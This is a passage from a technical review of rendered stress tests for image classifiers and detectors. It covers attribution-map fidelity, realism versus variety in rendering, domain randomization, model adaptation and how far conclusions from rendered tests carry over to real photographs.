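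The test used 60 new frames in which the patch matched the original model's prediction. Both copies agreed with the original equally well, so their outputs did not reveal the shortcut, but their maps did. The weight on the patch was 3.5 times the chance level in the first copy's map and 0.7 times in the second's. DFF between the original and the first copy was about twice that between the original and the second.

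This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a shortcut in the steering model. But the experiment compared different models on the same pictures, not one model on different pictures, as a test of rendering does. An early attempt to plant a misleading cue in the synthetic pictures produced no significant change in DFF. Safaei and colleagues attribute this to the simplified method they used to plant the cue. A similar test with the two YOLOP models also failed.

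The same study casts doubt on some of the earlier results. It used 96 real frames and ten image generators. The researchers also repeated part of the analysis on other scenes with a second mapping method. The two methods agreed well on which pairs had large differences for the drivable-area model (a correlation of 0.87), but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For those two models, a weak link between output and evidence may largely reflect unreliable maps. The drivable-area result is stronger because the two methods agreed and the correlation with output agreement was still weak (−0.14). Even for that model, DFF mostly reflected how much the picture had to change rather than where.

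Pairs with acceptable scores for appearance and output but very different evidence made up 14.8% of all cases, compared with the 13.5% expected if the two kinds of score were unrelated. Tuning the generators to reduce DFF also no longer gave a significant improvement.

### What the maps add to the shortcut question

Mechanism parity still tests for shortcuts more directly than the other measures, because a shortcut depends on which evidence the model uses. Suppose a classifier labels a rendered mug, shown in front of a street, as a parking meter. If it makes the same mistake on the matched photograph and both maps highlight the street, it probably relies on the background in real pictures too. If both maps highlight the mug instead, the mistake is more likely due to a hard view. If the classifier gets the photograph right and the render's map highlights a reflection that the scan recorded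 as part of the glaze, the render probably caused the mistake.

A low DFF doesn't mean the model is free of shortcuts. A classifier that relies only on the street in both pictures has nearly perfect mechanism parity. The tester has to check which regions the maps highlight as well as whether the maps match. Even then, a map can't separate texture from shape, because both are in the same place. It would highlight a zebra-skinned mug whether the classifier used the stripes or the handle.

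Safaei and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit in *Quantifying Fidelity*. DFF suits simulations that copy a real scene, but in a stress test the tester moves objects, adds hazards or changes the weather, so the altered scene has no real counterpart. They suggest using the maps in these tests to check whether the model's evidence stays stable as the render changes. This is another in-render contrast, using maps instead of scores, so it has the same limitation.

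## Does more realistic rendering solve the problem?

More realistic rendering might reduce failures caused by a render's artificial look, but most research on realism covers models trained on renders and then used on photographs. Realism may matter differently in a stress test, where models trained on photographs are tested on renders.

### What makes a render realistic

Rasterisation is the fastest way to draw a 3D scene. The program projects each polygon of the mesh onto the image, finds the pixels it covers, and colours them with a short formula based on the surface's angle to the lights. Basic rasterisation shades each surface separately, so a red wall doesn't tint the white mug beside it.

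A physically based renderer approximates the rendering equation. *The Power of Light* (2026), a study of lighting in synthetic training images, gives it in full, and in simplified notation it is

L_out = L_emitted + ∫ f · L_in · cos θ dω

L_out is the light that leaves a point on a surface towards the camera. L_emitted is the light the surface itself produces, which is zero for a mug. The integral adds up the light L_in arriving from every direction ω, where f describes how the material reflects it and cos θ reduces the contribution of light that arrives at a slant. The equation is hard to solve because some of the light reaching the mug comes from the wall, which in turn receives some light from the mug. A path tracer follows many random light paths and averages them. Using four times as many paths halves the graininess of the picture.

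Suppose a lamp delivers 100 units of light to a wall, the wall reflects half of it, and a tenth of the reflected light reaches the shaded side of a mug. A renderer that includes only direct light gives that side 0 units instead of 5, so a handle there may disappear in black shadow.

Materials matter as well. In *Generating Images with Physics-Based Rendering for an Industrial Object Detection Task*, Eversberg and Lambrecht (2021) set a metal turbine blade's surface colour, roughness, shininess and metallic quality by hand. They lit some scenes with point lamps and others with 360-degree panoramas of real rooms, which also give a shiny object plausible surroundings to reflect.

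The last step is the camera. A simple virtual camera keeps everything in focus and can record any brightness, but a real lens blurs objects that are too near or too far, and a real sensor adds noise and turns very bright areas plain white.

### Errors of appearance and errors of content

These components affect how a scene looks, but not which objects it contains, where they are or how large they are. Zakharov and Ambrus similarly distinguish an appearance gap from a content gap. In Ross and colleagues' test, the rubber duck as big as a remote control is a content error. A path tracer would make the duck look more realistic without correcting its size.

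The two kinds of error need different repairs. A tester can fix a mug's overly dark shadow by adding indirect light, but a mug that floats two centimetres above the table has to be moved. Better lighting may even make the gap more obvious.

Some errors are hard to classify. A missing shadow under the mug is an error of appearance, but it also makes the mug seem to float. A tester can fix one kind of error at a time to find out which matters more.

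### Realism in training images

The BOP Challenge 2020, a competition in estimating the position and orientation of known objects, was an early large trial of training images made with physically based rendering. The organisers supplied 350,000 of these images, and that year neural networks caught up with older methods based on geometric matching. The networks had also improved, so this result alone doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

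Eversberg and Lambrecht found that a detector trained on objects in realistic indoor scenes scored up to 24% higher than one trained on simply rendered objects placed over photographs. Rendering each image for 720 seconds instead of 15 improved the score by only 6% on one dataset and not at all on another, while placing the objects in a scene like the one in the test photographs improved it by up to 16%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the content of the images.

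More recently, in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) rendered 32 small industrial parts, such as screws and washers. They trained detectors on sets of 4,000 renders, repeating each training run six times, and tested them on 508 photographs. The score below is mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it raises false alarms. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true box by at least half.

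| Shape of the parts | Surface of the parts | Background | Score on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | Random materials | Random | 95.1 |
| Design files | Realistic, made by hand | Random | 92.5 |
| Design files | Realistic, made by hand | Scan of the real setting | 92.1 |
| Scanned | Random materials | Random | 92.8 |
| Scanned | Scanned | Random | 86.6 |

Random materials did better than realistic ones on the same shapes, and a realistic background did not improve the results. The scanned surfaces did worst, probably because the scans included shadows and lighting from the original room, much as 3DB's objects included reflections.

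Letting the parts fall and settle under simulated gravity, instead of placing them at random, made the content more realistic. Removing this step lowered the detector's score more than removing any other. Copying the real camera's lens geometry also helped, but less.

*The Power of Light* reports that indirect light also improves training. The researchers trained detectors on renders of parts from a model factory, using 18 combinations of camera, brightness and surroundings. However, the best results came from a camera view in which the full factory supplied both the indirect light and a varied background. Rendering the same factory without reflected light would separate the effect of the light from that of the background.

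More realistic rendering doesn't always improve performance. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* compares renders of laboratory plates at three levels of realism, with 1,000 images per level. The model had to outline the large wells in each plate and the small patches of virus damage inside them. On photographs, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for the wells after training on the most realistic renders, 0.21 after the middle level and 0.54 after the least realistic. For the patches, the middle level gave the best score, 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the most realistic and 0.06 for the least. Renders that look better to a person may still get wrong the details that a task depends on.

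### Variety against realism

Hofmeijer and colleagues write in their 2026 review that more variety often helps a model transfer from synthetic to real images more than greater realism does. They cite two studies, but neither tests this claim cleanly.

*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018) compared two sets of rendered training images by training three car detectors on each and testing them on real KITTI pictures. One set showed cars with random surfaces, lighting and positions over unrelated photographs, with floating shapes added as distractions. The other was Virtual KITTI, which recreates real KITTI driving videos. Two detectors did better with the random cars (71.5 against 64.6, and 46.3 against 36.1). The third, which was the best overall, did slightly better with Virtual KITTI (79.7 against 78.1).

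The random set also had 100,000 images, 40 times as many as the other set. Tremblay and colleagues argue that the extra images take almost no effort to produce, which is a good reason to use them but doesn't show that variety made the difference. Their tests within the random set show clearly that variety helped these cartoon-like renders. Keeping the lighting constant lowered the score from 73.7 to 67.6, and removing the random surfaces from the cars lowered it to 69.0. However, these tests don't compare variety with realism.

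When Tremblay and colleagues set their detectors to find nearly every car, those trained on randomly placed cars raised more false alarms than those trained on Virtual KITTI. The researchers suggest that the content of the random images was the problem, because the detectors couldn't learn from them how parked cars line up.

In the second study, *Synthetic Industrial Object Detection* (Araya-Martinez, Sanchis Reig and colleagues, 2025), simple methods, such as selecting renders by brightness or by a compact fingerprint of the picture, beat generative AI methods at preparing training images. The best selection method scored 98% on one dataset and 67% on the other. This result holds for renders that already vary enough. It is evidence against redrawing pictures with generative AI, which is one resource-intensive route to realism, but the study compares redrawing with selection and so doesn't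 measure what variety adds.

The comparison of materials in *SynthRender* supports the claim better than either, because it kept the shapes the same and random surfaces beat realistic ones by 2.6 points. The number of images probably isn't a major factor in that comparison. Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues note that doubling a set of 4,000 renders raised the score only from 96.1 to 96.4 in *Domain Randomization for Object Detection in Manufacturing Applications using Synthetic Data* (Zhu, Henningsson and colleagues, 2025).

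The researchers who rendered the laboratory plates conclude the opposite, that realism matters more than the size or diversity of the image set. Part of their evidence is that a mixed set of 90 renders and 10 photographs beat the 1,000 most realistic renders at finding the small patches. But that mixed set added photographs rather than improving the renderer. In their rendered sets, the more realistic pictures were also more diverse by their own measure, so the effects of realism and diversity are hard to separate.

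The claim is reasonable for the surfaces of objects but much weaker for their arrangement, where plausible content often helps. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that neither realism nor variation alone will close the gap.

An unrealistic image that is useful for training may not work as well in a stress test. A purple mug with a brick pattern can be a good training image because it teaches the model to ignore colour and pattern. But if a model trained on photographs fails to recognise the same mug in a test, the strange surface itself may be the cause.

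### Realism in test images

Few studies seem to have kept a scene fixed, changed only the quality of the render, and tested a model trained on photographs. *Evaluation of Image Features Using a Photorealistic Virtual World* (Kaneva, Torralba and Freeman, 2011), an early related study, compared methods for matching the same spot in two pictures. The methods ranked very similarly on renders and photographs of the Statue of Liberty. This supports using good renders to rank methods, but it doesn't show how good the renders had to be.

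Comparing the two versions of Virtual KITTI comes closer to answering this question. A tracker scored almost the same on both in ordinary scenes, but its scores differed in simulated rain. That difference may not be due to the graphics alone, because the weather effects had also changed.

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, provide a larger comparison with a fixed scene. They took driving videos from two districts in South Korea and rebuilt them in a simulator that already contained the districts' roads, buildings and terrain. They replaced each vehicle with the most similar one in the simulator's library. They then used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the renders look like photographs, having trained it on pairs of renders and real frames from the same districts.

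Three detectors trained on real frames were each tested on all three versions. The percentages in brackets show each score as a share of the same detector's score on real frames.

| Detector | Real frames | Raw renders | Redrawn renders | Part of the gap removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 (47.5%) | 32.0 (61.3%) | 26 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 (57.6%) | 37.0 (69.2%) | 27 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 (51.4%) | 35.5 (58.7%) | 15 |

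The more realistic rendering raised the detectors' scores by 4.4 to 7.2 points but left most of the gap in place. Part of the remaining gap came from a content error. The corners of the rebuilt vehicles were on average 0.565 metres from their real positions, and Lim and colleagues scored the detectors against those real positions. A detector could therefore locate a car correctly in the rendered image and still lose credit. Scoring the raw renders against the simulator's own positions would show how much of the gap came from misplaced cars.

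Redrawing the same renders helped FCOS3D much more when Lim and colleagues used them for training than when they used them for testing. FCOS3D scored 37.59 on real pictures after training on real frames, 6.86 after training on the raw renders, and 33.94 after training on the redrawn ones. Redrawing therefore raised the score from 18% to 90% of the real-data result, whereas in the test it raised FCOS3D only from 47.5% to 61.3%. The two experiments used different sets of real pictures, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but they show that the benefit of realism in training would be a misleading estimate of its benefit in a stress test.

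### What a realistic makeover changes

Redrawing a render can also change its content. Lim and colleagues mention semantic flipping, where a generator turns one kind of thing into another. They tried several ways of passing the render to the generator. One closely preserved the road layout and shapes but left the simulator's look visible, and another lost thin structures such as lane markings. The leftover artificial look may be the better fault for a stress test, because a tester can measure it more easily than a missing lane line.

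*RenderBench* measures how well four video systems preserve a scene when they redraw it. It uses 12 real scenes rebuilt in 3D, with 1,496 matching frames. It gives each system a plain render and some real reference pictures, then compares the system's output with the real video.

| Video | Colour error | Edge agreement | Depth error | Object overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain render | 10.82 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
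| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 9.44 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Wan2.2-VACE-Fun | 5.52 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| MiniMax H3 | 4.61 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 2.79 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

Lower is better for the two errors, and higher is better for the other two measures. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 brought the colours closer to the real video but made the edges and depth worse than in the plain render. The other three improved on the render in all four columns, but even for the best of them, object outlines overlapped the real ones by only about 0.62 out of 1.

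These scores measure geometry only indirectly, because the researchers used programs to estimate depth and outlines from the finished pictures. Such programs may work better on realistic surfaces, which would explain how redrawing could seem to improve a render's geometry. The systems also had real pictures of the scene to copy from. A tester who puts elephant skin on a teapot has no such picture, and the generator may produce something closer to the ordinary teapots it was trained on.

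The danger is greatest when the tested factor is unusual, because a generator trained on ordinary pictures may replace it with something more common. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of upright fire engines and 50% of overturned ones in plain renders. After the generator redraws the images, the figures are 88% and 80%, so the drop shrinks from 30 points to 8. The tester might conclude that the artificial look caused most of the original failure, even if the generator had turned some of the overturned engines upright.

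But suppose the generator has turned 60% of the overturned engines back upright, and the classifier recognises those at the usual 88%. They then contribute 52.8 of the 80 points. The other 27.2 come from the 40% that are still overturned, so the classifier recognises 68% of those. Its accuracy therefore drops by 20 points, not 8, on pictures that really show an overturned engine.

To check whether the generator changed the factor being tested, such as pose, the tester should have people judge that factor in the redrawn pictures without knowing what the original render showed. Discarding the altered pictures doesn't fully solve the problem, because the generator may correct the most extreme poses most often, which would leave an easier set. The tester should therefore also compare the classifier's accuracy on the original renders of the kept and discarded pictures. If accuracy was much higher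 for the kept ones, discarding the others made the test easier.

### Matching the realism to the factor

Realism matters most in the parts of a picture whose rendering errors would grow or shrink as the tested factor changes, so a tester rarely needs every part to be equally realistic.

| Factor under test | What needs the most care | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the lamp | Materials, indirect light | Old highlights stay in place, or shadows turn black |
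| Background | Light from the new surroundings, contact shadows | The object looks pasted in, more so in some places than others |
| Pose | Complete mesh, stable support | A crude underside comes into view, or the object floats |
| Distance | Lens blur, sensor noise, fine surface detail | Distant objects look too sharp, or close ones too smooth |

A test that moves a lamp around metal tools needs accurate materials, because renders of metal objects tended to agree less well with photographs of the same objects in 3DB's studio room. Hours of extra rendering may add little to a test that rotates a matt plastic bowl under soft light.

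More realism also can't tell a shortcut from a hard view, since either could cause a failure even on a perfect render.

A simple check is to render the whole test at two levels of quality, with the same objects, positions and camera. Suppose tipping a mug over lowers the score by 30 points in quick renders and by 18 in slow, physically based ones. Then the lower quality accounts for 12 of the 30 points. If the drop is 30 points in both, the simpler lighting probably didn't cause it. But both versions use the same mesh, so if the mug's base is badly modelled, the mistake will appear in both.

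## Can randomizing renders or adapting the model separate the two explanations?

A tester can render the scene in many looks, rather than at only two levels of quality, and check whether the failure appears in all of them. The tester can also train the model briefly on ordinary renders, so that their synthetic look is no longer new to it. Researchers developed both methods mainly to improve models, and using them to diagnose a failure takes some care.

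### Randomization as a training method

Domain randomization means varying textures, lights, backgrounds and camera settings widely across renders so that no single rendered look dominates. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, an early example, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate eight simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table. They varied the lights, camera position and object positions from picture to picture, and included up to ten distracting objects in each. They gave every surface a random flat colour, gradient or chequered pattern, and used a basic renderer not intended for realism.

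On 480 real webcam pictures, the network's estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. Errors grew considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 random combinations of textures. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of training, the error on real pictures with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The original network had learned to ignore these objects because its training pictures included them.

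Randomizing renders is meant to vary them so much that a photograph is just one more variation to the model. Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that more variety doesn't guarantee that training covers the conditions a model will meet in use. They also note that researchers have explored synthetic data much less for probing models than for training them.

### Randomization as a test

Randomizing textures in a stress test can show how much a factor's effect depends on the look of the renders, but the model is already trained and learns nothing from them. Suppose a classifier does worse on a mug that has tipped over. The tester renders the upright and tipped mug under one lamp on one table, then repeats the pair with other lamps, tables, backgrounds, amounts of camera noise and, if possible, another renderer. Every look has to include both positions, or differences between looks will mix with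 the effect of tipping.

For looks that differ only in how the software draws the same scene, the factor effect in look j is

b + dⱼ

As before, b is the effect on photographs, and dⱼ is what rendering adds to it in look j. Averaging over many looks gives b plus the average of the dⱼ, which is close to b only if the rendering errors mostly cancel out. If every look uses the same badly scanned mug, every dⱼ includes the same scanning error, and randomizing the looks can't remove it.

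| Result across looks | What it supports | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similar drop in every look | The factor causes the failure | All the looks share an error, such as a bad mesh |
| Drop in only some looks | A rendering flaw in those looks | Real lamps or clutter may change the drop too |
| Errors move to the cue's usual class in every look | A shortcut | The change may make the object resemble that class |
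| Low scores before and after the change | Neither explanation | The looks may be too strange for the model |

The second row is the hardest to interpret because a drop that changes with the light isn't necessarily caused by a rendering flaw. A real mug on its side may also be harder to recognise under a dim lamp. A drop that changes when only the renderer changes is much better evidence of a flaw.

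Small samples can also make the drop seem to differ between looks. With 100 independent images per cell, five looks with measured drops between 22 and 38 points may have the same underlying drop.

The tester also shouldn't randomize the suspected cue. To test whether a classifier relies on coffee to recognise mugs, for example, the tester has to control the liquid in them.

Camera effects are among the easiest things to vary because testers can add them to finished renders. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026), a study of detecting flowers and pods on cowpea plants, distinguishes an image-formation gap, which comes from the camera, from a scene-content gap. The researchers added random camera effects after rendering and switched off the detector's usual random changes to its training images, so that any improvement could be attributed to the camera effects. They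 used this method for training, but it would also suit a stress test because it leaves the scene unchanged.

### Randomizing fine detail

PASTA, another training method, randomizes a property that differs between renders and photographs. The Fourier transform, a mathematical operation, breaks a picture down into waves, from coarse to fine. The amplitude of a wave is its strength, and its phase determines where its crests fall. Phase carries most of the recognisable content. In *PASTA*, Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022) found that the amplitudes of fine waves vary less in renders than in photographs, probably because rendered surfaces such as roads have less varied texture.

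PASTA leaves the phase alone and multiplies each amplitude by a random number that averages 1. The standard deviation of that number is

σ = (2α √((m² + n²) / (H² + W²)))ᵏ + β

Here m and n are the wave's frequencies in the two directions, and H and W are the picture's height and width. With the published settings (α = 3, k = 2, β = 0.25), σ rises from 0.25 for the coarsest waves to 9.25 for the finest.

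Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a network on pictures from a video game to label every pixel of a street scene. PASTA, which varies the fine waves more than the coarse ones, raised the network's average score on three sets of real photographs from 27.4 to 43.8. Varying all the waves equally scored 3.9 points lower than PASTA. Varying the coarse waves more than the fine ones scored 8.9, well below ordinary training. Fine detail therefore seems to matter a great deal when a network learns from these renders.

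A model trained on photographs has learned from varied fine detail, so the lower variation in renders may not affect its accuracy. A tester could check this by reducing the variation in the fine detail of photographs to the level found in renders. If the model's accuracy hardly falls, the lower variation probably didn't cause its failures on renders. The tester could also apply PASTA to both the ordinary and the changed renders, using gentler settings because strong ones can hide the picture's content.

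### Twenty classifiers in random scenes

Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, ran a large randomized test on 20 ImageNet classifiers. They used objects from 100 ImageNet classes and rendered each object 5,000 times in Blender. In every render they varied nine settings together: four for the camera, three for the light, and the background's hue and saturation. For each answer, they calculated

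margin = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

The margin is positive when the classifier is right. A regression then estimated how the margin changed with each setting while the others varied. Camera distance had the largest effect. Distance and elevation (how high or low the camera was) were both among the three most influential settings for every classifier, while lighting mattered less.

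Because the lighting and background colour varied throughout, no single lighting setup or background colour can explain these effects. But every render came from the same software and kept the object's original materials, so the renders could still share errors. Galella and colleagues say that MAPS is for comparing models' sensitivities, not for measuring how robust the models would be in use.

Their ranking also depends on how widely they varied each setting, because they measured every effect relative to that setting's spread. Camera distance ranged from 1 to 8, so an object could shrink to about an eighth of its width. A few long objects, such as a bullet train, covered very few pixels even at distance 1. Some of the distance effect therefore probably comes from renders in which the object is too small to recognise, and a narrower range would have made distance look less important.

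A second regression includes terms for pairs of settings, such as elevation and light power. These terms are the most useful for checking whether an effect persists when the look of the render changes. If elevation had the same effect under every light, its terms with the light settings would be close to zero.

### Three levels of light

Alcorn and colleagues included a smaller check of this kind in their experiment on strange poses. They rendered their 30 objects in random poses under bright, medium and dark light. For each object, they took the largest difference in accuracy between any two light levels. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points.

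Such a small difference doesn't show that light hardly matters, because the median accuracy was only 3.09% and could not fall much further. An object with accuracies of 4.2%, 3.1% and 1.9% would fit both figures, yet the classifier would recognise it more than twice as often in the best light as in the worst. A better check would also use all three lights on objects in ordinary poses, where accuracy was 83.23%. This would show whether the drop from ordinary to random poses changes with the light.

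The wrong labels are more informative. Alcorn and colleagues listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object at each of three light levels. For the median object, 47.1% of the distinct labels on its three lists appeared on all three, or about 29 to 36 of the 50 labels on each list. Three lists drawn at random from 1,000 labels would share almost none. However, 132 labels turned up for all 30 objects, so part of the overlap may come from labels that the classifier tends to give any odd picture. Comparing the lists of different objects under the same light would show how large that part is.

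All three levels also used the same renderer and materials, with white light from straight above. The check makes brightness an unlikely cause of the failures, but it didn't test other features of the rendered look.

### Adapting the model to ordinary renders

A tester can adapt the model by training it further on renders that show objects only in ordinary views, then repeat the stress test with new objects. If the failure disappears, the rendered look probably caused it. If it remains, the tested factor is the more likely cause.

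The lightest form of adaptation changes only the model's normalization statistics. Many networks rescale each internal feature x like this:

x′ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance over the training photographs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The tester replaces μ and σ² with values measured on ordinary renders and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

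*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) used this method on photographs. It typically lowered a standard error score by 10 to 15 points on pictures with artificial damage such as noise and blur, but it didn't help substantially on ObjectNet. The researchers suggest that the main problem on ObjectNet is the features the models have learned to use. The diagnostic test is based on this reasoning, although changing the statistics can't repair some rendering flaws, such as a missing shadow under a mug. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, found that the method helps significantly with only a narrow set of shifts and sometimes makes performance worse.

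A stronger option is to refit the last layer, which turns the network's features into labels. Fine-tuning goes further and lets every layer change. Both give the model a better chance of adapting to renders, but they also make it less like the model the tester wanted to diagnose.

### CLIP before and after adaptation

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, came close to this design, though they wanted to measure robustness rather than explain failures on renders. They adapted 11 models to renders of 54 kinds of object in one standard pose, size, position, background and light colour. They then tested the models on unseen objects, changing one factor at a time. They also report CLIP's scores without adaptation. The adapted scores for changed factors below are calculated from their published drops.

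| Renders | CLIP as trained (%) | Last layer refitted (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.1 | 72.2 | 81.9 |
| Pose varied | 16.0 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Size varied | 18.4 | 52.4 | 65.2 |
| Background varied | 23.6 | 46.8 | 65.2 |
| Light colour varied | 28.3 | 69.6 | 79.9 |

Adaptation greatly raised CLIP's score on standard renders, partly by adjusting it to the rendered look and partly by giving it examples of what each label covered. Without adaptation, CLIP had to match each picture to a phrase such as "a photo of a mug".

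The fine-tuned model still got most answers wrong when the pose was varied. A general difficulty with renders can't explain this, because the same model recognised 81.9% of the standard renders. Pose is the more likely cause, unless the objects have flaws that appear only when they are turned.

The results for size are harder to interpret because the absolute and relative drops changed in opposite directions. Varying size lowered CLIP's accuracy by 11.7 points before adaptation and by 16.6 points after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model kept 80% of its correct answers when size varied, compared with 61% before. Testers therefore have to choose a scale to judge whether a failure disappeared after adaptation, as in the four-cell comparison.

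The same issue affects Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning hurt robustness relative to refitting the last layer. They base this on the average drop in accuracy, which grew from 19.8 to 20.4 points. But average accuracy on the varied renders rose from about 52.5% to 62.3%, and the drop grew because accuracy on the standard renders rose slightly more.

### Why adaptation can mislead

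Fine-tuning may have caused part of the pose problem. It showed CLIP every object in only the standard pose, which may have made the model more dependent on that pose. When the pose varied, CLIP lost 47% of its correct answers before fine-tuning and 62% after.

Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that adaptation can easily add a shortcut. They varied a factor during training for only 27 of the 54 kinds of object. The drops for the two halves then differed by about 50 points, even for light colour, which had caused a drop of only about 3 points in fine-tuned models when nothing varied in training. A likely reason is that coloured light appeared only with certain labels and so became a cue. A tester should therefore adapt the model on all kinds of object under the same ordinary conditions.

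Adaptation can also remove a real shortcut. Suppose a classifier relies on kitchens to recognise mugs, and the tester adapts it on renders of all kinds of objects in front of a blank wall. The classifier may learn to use the mug's shape instead. It then stops failing on renders of mugs in front of a street, and the tester wrongly blames the earlier failures on the rendered look, although the original model would also fail on photos of mugs in a real street.

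A failure that remains after randomization or adaptation isn't necessarily a shortcut either, since some views may simply be hard to recognize. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) reports that networks made errors even when the camera and light settings of their training and test renders came from the same uniform distribution. Those errors can't come from an unfamiliar rendered look or from a range of settings missing from training.

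To make the test more reliable, the tester can adapt one copy of the model on ordinary renders and a control copy, for equally long, on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Suppose tipping a mug over in a render lowers the original model's score by 30 points, the control copy's by 26, and the render-trained copy's by 10. Extra training on these kinds of object then accounts for about 4 points of the 20-point improvement, and training on renders accounts for the other 16.

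The tester should also test the render-adapted copy on photographs of tipped mugs. If it does better than the original there too, adaptation has changed how the model handles tipping, not just how it handles renders. The tester should also retest all the other factors, since Sarkar found that a repair aimed at one sensitivity can be followed by a rise in others.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to adapt photo-trained models to renders before diagnosing them. Galella and colleagues tested their classifiers without adaptation. *PoseBench* (2026) avoids retraining by comparing a model's features for new renders with those for a gallery of renders in known poses, then comparing its features for real photographs with the same gallery. The layer with the most information about pose was in the middle of the network under controlled conditions, but deeper when appearance varied more. A tester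 who reads or refits only one layer could therefore mistake a poor choice of layer for a failure of the whole model.

### The spacecraft study

Dolgov's study of spacecraft combined adaptation with randomization. He started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's photographs and added output layers to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation. He trained these layers on 28,000 simulated images, either keeping the rest of the network frozen or also training its last stage. In half of the runs, he randomly varied the images' brightness and contrast and added glare, blur and noise. He then tested the networks on real images of a mock-up in diffuse light or under a harsh lamp. The table gives the average rotation error in radians, for which random guessing would score about 2.21.

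| Last stage | Images varied | Simulated | Real, diffuse light | Real, harsh lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 1.04 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| Frozen | Yes | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| Trained | No | 0.32 | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Trained | Yes | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.47 |

This design separates the effect of adapting the network from the effect of varying the images, and shows that the effect of varying the images depends on whether the network is adapted. When the last stage was frozen, varied images helped more under the harsh lamp than in diffuse light. When the last stage was trained, they reduced the error in diffuse light by 0.18, but changed the error under the harsh lamp by no more than it differed between training runs.

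Dolgov designed the variations to imitate harsh sunlight, but the altered images were closer to the diffusely lit photographs, though not very close to either set. A tester who randomizes renders could likewise believe that they cover harsh lamplight when they don't.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also badly wrong. Dolgov used 1,000 new simulated images to find an angle that 90% of the rotation errors fell within, which was about half a radian for the networks with a trained last stage. That angle still covered about 90% of errors on other simulated images, but only 9 to 15% under the harsh lamp and 21 to 38% in diffuse light. Updating the last stage's normalization statistics with unlabelled real images reduced the average error under the harsh lamp by 0.16 radians but raised coverage there only to 11 to 20%. Adaptation can therefore make a model more accurate while leaving its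 uncertainty estimates almost as misleading.

The models learned their task from renders, so they may have failed under the harsh lamp either because the renders contained no such highlights or because the models relied on cues found only in simulated images. The design can't separate these two causes.

In one control experiment, Dolgov replaced the frozen network's normalization statistics, which came from ImageNet photographs, with statistics from simulated images, then retrained the output layers. The error on simulated images rose from 1.03 to 1.39 radians. Adapting a photo-trained network to renders in this way can therefore make it worse on renders, so a tester who sees a failure persist after adaptation could wrongly blame the factor under test.

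## Which conclusions from rendered tests hold on real images?

How safely testers can rely on rendered results without photographing every scene depends on what they conclude from them. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 30 points lower on renders of overturned mugs. Concluding that it will misclassify some real overturned mugs requires much less agreement between renders and photographs than concluding that its accuracy on photographs will also fall by 30 points.

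| Conclusion about real images | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A failure exists | The model also fails on at least one real example of that kind |
| A factor hurts | Rendering doesn't account for the whole drop (b is below zero) |
| One factor hurts more than another | Rendering doesn't exaggerate one factor enough to change the order |
| One model beats another | The models' rendering gaps differ by less than the better model's real lead |
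| The drop has a given size | Rendering barely changes the drop (d is close to zero) |
| This exact scene fails | The model also fails on the matching photograph |

Conclusions further down the table are generally harder to support. The order isn't strict, because a large difference between two models can be easier to confirm than a small difference between two factors.

Much of the direct evidence comes from robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", into movements. Researchers often train these policies on recordings from real robots and test them in simulation, much as a rendered stress test uses synthetic images to test a classifier trained on photographs. But robots also have to grip and lift things, so a simulator with perfect images can still give the wrong result if it simulates friction badly.

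### A failure exists

A single real example shows that a kind of failure isn't confined to rendered images. Researchers have found such examples in photographs taken from unusual viewpoints and in tests on real robots. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots complete household tasks safely. In simulation, a policy called GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked an object over before opening a drawer, and it did the same on a real robot arm. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) tested whether three policies could put a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded both in simulation and in reality, while the third, Octo, repeatedly failed to grasp the carrot in both.

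The researchers chose these examples, so the examples don't show what share of simulated failures also occur on real images. A failure may exist even if a rendered test didn't find it.

### A factor hurts

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) illustrate both points in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*. Their study uses point clouds instead of pictures. A point cloud is a set of points in space, which a LiDAR sensor produces by measuring distances with laser pulses. They recorded self-driving race cars on an oval track and replayed the same drives in a simulator. They trained one copy of a detector, PointRCNN, on the real data and another on the simulated data. The table gives PointRCNN's average precision, where a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least 70%.

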